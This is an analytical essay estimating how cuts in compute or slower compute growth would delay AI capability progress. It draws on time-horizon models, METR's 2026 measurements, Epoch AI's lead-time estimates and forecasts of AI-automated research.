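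Lost experiments slow a developer's progress later, because a method that researchers fail to discover this year would have gone into a model released next year or later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) treats the pace of capability progress as proportional to the square root of research compute. By that rule, a developer left with half its research compute progresses at 71% of its former pace and loses about 3.5 months of progress in the first year. With a tenth of the compute, it progresses at 32% of its former pace and loses about eight months (own arithmetic). The square root is an assumption, but the AI Futures Model's rule gives similar figures for research effort, 76% and 40%.

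Algorithmic progress might slow only gradually if companies stopped adding compute and staff. In a reply to Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a forum essay, one commenter guessed with low confidence that the rate of progress would take two or three years to halve. Meanwhile, companies could get more out of the chips and people they already had. Recovering from a tenfold cut in compute through algorithmic progress alone would take 2.1 years if the rate of improvement stayed at threefold a year, and 3.1 years if it started there and halved every two and a half years (own arithmetic).

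Because of this lag, a developer under pressure has a reason to cut experiments first, and outsiders will find it hard to judge the damage from a recent shortage by looking at the latest models.

### When growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50% success on METR's software tasks doubled about every seven months, while research and development compute grew at a steady rate.

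Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the gain from better methods and E is experiment compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation gives how fast methods improve. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of methods is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If methods run ahead of experiments, this ratio falls and progress slows. If they lag behind, it rises. Growth therefore settles at the rate at which A^β and E^λ grow equally fast:

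growth of methods = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experiment compute

Suppose a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by s%. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research and development compute, both grow at the same rate g, and so:

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

The horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so s must have been roughly constant. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

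The multiplier s × (1 + λ ÷ β) is about 0.89 with the values Whitfill and colleagues use, 0.454 for s and 0.95 for λ ÷ β (own arithmetic). The horizon therefore grows almost as fast as compute, although training compute alone has a much weaker effect. If methods stay the same, a tenfold cut in training compute shortens the horizon to about a third. At one doubling every seven months, that is a delay of 10.5 months, close to the 10 months from the simpler formula (own arithmetic).

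In the second equation, the delay grows over time, which the simpler formula leaves out. If a developer loses 90% of its research and development compute and then grows the rest fivefold a year, its compute stays permanently 17 months behind its old path. Methods depend on experiments in this model, so they gradually fall 17 months behind too. The total delay starts at about 10 months and grows to 17. If the developer loses half its compute instead, the delay grows from three months to five (own inference).

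Including human researchers in the calculation makes little difference. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45%, compared with 50% when researchers are left out.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to check whether s is constant. Each family has models of several sizes built with nearly the same methods, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

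If s is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. Across 30 data points and a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, one shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the families. The largest models fell somewhat below this line.

Part of that levelling off may come from Meta's use of the same amount of text to train every size of Llama 3.1, which is not the best use of a larger budget. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss according to the Chinchilla formula. This raised the share explained to 94.9%, but some levelling off remained.

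The fit supports the first equation over the range of the test. It provides no evidence on the second, because methods do not change within a family of models. That slower compute growth would also slow the improvement of methods therefore remains an assumption. With λ ÷ β at 0.95, this assumption accounts for almost half of the predicted slowdown in horizons (own arithmetic). Two families from 2024 are also a narrow basis for forecasts into the 2030s, and neither includes much of the reinforcement learning that developers have since expanded.

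### A one-month task in 2029 or 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on press reports of OpenAI's own projections for its computing budget up to 2030. They assumed that chip performance per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its past pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

On this path, AI systems complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer because the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability are much shorter than those it can complete with 50% reliability, so more of the progress has to happen after compute growth slows. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles every 7 months before the slowdown and every 14 months after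 it, a milestone four doublings past the start of the slowdown comes 28 months late, and one eight doublings past it comes 56 months late (own arithmetic).

A bend in the scaling curve would lengthen the delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let s fall as compute grows, one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrived seven years behind the trend line instead of two. The projected dates are therefore very sensitive to small changes in the curve.

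The model assumes that experiment compute is the only input that limits how fast methods improve, so AI systems cannot speed up progress by doing more of the research themselves. Whitfill and colleagues say that their forecast holds only if compute is the bottleneck, or until AI systems begin to speed up progress in this way.

### What the 2026 measurements say

Time horizons in early 2026 were ahead of the seven-month trend. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data, as they stood in October:

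| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that Cotra later thought 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable.

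The jump is hard to measure. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, because METR had few tasks that were too difficult for it. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. The 80% horizon partly supports this, since it barely rose from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6.

Still, the faster trend does not depend on one model. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, down from 165 days with the old set. If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 131 days from 12 hours, it will reach a working month of about 167 hours in mid-2027, before the forecast slowdown begins. The 2033 forecast would then be far too late. At the same pace, the 80% horizon would reach a working month in late 2028 (own arithmetic).

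A horizon that doubles every 131 days is also hard to reconcile with the proportional rule. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which under the rule implies a doubling time of almost seven months. The faster pace would require compute to grow nearly ninefold a year (own arithmetic). The difference could come from reinforcement learning, AI assistance with research or measurement errors. If it came from better training methods that needed little extra compute, future horizons would depend less on chips than the model predicts.

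METR extended its tests in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task requires judgement. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by an AI model were useful.

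Tests with automatic scoring may exaggerate how much useful work a model can do. METR (2026) warns that a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, because some need a success rate of 98% or more. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on real research tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implies.

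The 2026 results cast more doubt on the forecast dates than on the claim that slower growth in compute would slow progress. Compute was still growing quickly, so nobody has yet observed what happens when that growth slows.

### Why compute growth may slow

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow because larger projects take longer to complete. It calls the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting model its lead time, and estimates how the main obstacles change with the size of the investment:

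| Obstacle | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

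Because investors do not know whether a thousandfold expansion of compute would earn a return, they will probably pay for a tenfold expansion first, see how well the resulting products sell and then decide on the next step. Each tenfold increase adds about a year to the wait for those sales results. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute, worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 if that growth continued, but around 2035 with longer lead times.

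The five-year difference depends on the longer waits accumulating as compute grows, as they do in Epoch AI's calculation. If each tenfold increase instead added a single year, the trillion-dollar mark would be delayed by only about two years (own arithmetic). Epoch AI also considers it plausible that lead times grow by as little as four months per tenfold increase. Some companies build much faster than usual. For example, xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

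The slowdown had not clearly begun by late 2026. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending that year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in Epoch AI's example. Gigawatt-scale data centres now take about 2.1 years to build, near the lower end of the estimate for very large sites. However, OpenAI's plans for 2027 suggest slightly slower growth. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI's data-centre capacity reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, its power will have grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold in 2024 and 2025.

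Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year to maintain fourfold growth, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. It does not expect progress to stop, because even constant spending would add chips for years and the chips would keep improving.

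Training runs may reach a separate limit sooner, since Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach their longest useful length, about nine months, by 2027. If runs stopped getting 1.4 times longer each year, yearly growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers used more chips to make up the difference (own arithmetic). They could do so for a year or two by moving chips from experiments to training, though this would slow progress in methods.

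*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, based on the cost of training systems. Nesov calculates that the computing power of these systems grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year, from GPT-4's cluster in 2022 to the one OpenAI planned for 2026. Costs rose 2.35-fold a year in the later part of that period. If that trend continued, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. If investors refuse to pay that much, growth in computing power falls to the rate at which chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Another 2,000-fold increase, like the one expected from 2022 to 2028, would then take until about 2050.

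Developers could also run short of text. Nesov estimates that a very sparse mixture-of-experts model trained on the $140 billion system would need 1,400 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute, while developers had disclosed datasets of about 40 trillion. They could repeat the text or train on video, but this would probably help less.

In the replies, another commenter estimated growth from chip supply instead of budgets. If production grows 1.3-fold a year and chips improve 1.2-fold, compute grows 1.56-fold a year. Nesov agreed that about 1.55-fold was plausible after allowing for some growth in budgets, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. The commenter who discussed the lag in algorithmic progress expected a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only in 2031 or 2032.

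The argument depends on AI failing to earn enough to justify larger budgets. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth in 2026 makes that failure less certain than it was in 2025, though it doesn't show that a single company could pay for a $770 billion system. The supply of chips probably won't force a slowdown before 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that, if investment continues, chip production could by then support training runs 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, compared with 10,000 times on the existing trend.

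Slower growth would also mean that a sudden loss of compute sets a developer back further. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a tenfold cut sets the developer back 10 months. If compute grows only 1.55-fold a year and better methods add a threefold gain, the same cut sets it back 18 months (own arithmetic).

### Could AI researchers make up for missing compute?

All of these slowdown forecasts would be too pessimistic if AI could speed up research enough to offset slower compute growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this could happen. Better AI could improve the technology used to develop the next generation, and the extra income it earns could pay for more research. In one of their simulations, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to explosive growth within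 six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation advances fast enough.

It is still unclear whether compute is such a bottleneck, because Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their analysis. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead examines how much each improvement in AI helps researchers produce the next one. It estimates that progress could sustain its own acceleration if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

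Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after models had gained 16 points since early 2025. This is the best available comparison, and it gives a productivity gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The reported fourfold gain is probably too high, so the true figure may be even lower. But the benefit seems to be increasing with each generation of models, and the threshold comes from rough estimates. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's economists say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

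The gains from AI research can run out quickly, as METR found when it asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Each could spend up to $10,000. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People need about $2,500 of labour for each 1%, and after a model had spent $3,300 at most, paying people was the better investment. The test covered only one unusual task, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

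In November 2026, however, METR reported, using evidence from inside Anthropic, that the company's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (with an interval of 1.3 to 3), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI could fully automate its own development within a year. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version of METR's report, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration depended on additional chips.

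Faster research would shorten the delay caused by a given cut in compute, but developers would still depend on chips. Anthropic's forecast of self-improving AI in *When AI builds itself* carries the condition "given enough compute". AI systems that do research also need chips to run. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer that loses chips keeps its human staff but loses AI researchers as well as capacity for experiments. If AI takes over most research labour, the small protection that human staff provide in Whitfill and colleagues' model would disappear, and halving compute growth would again halve the growth of time horizons (own inference).
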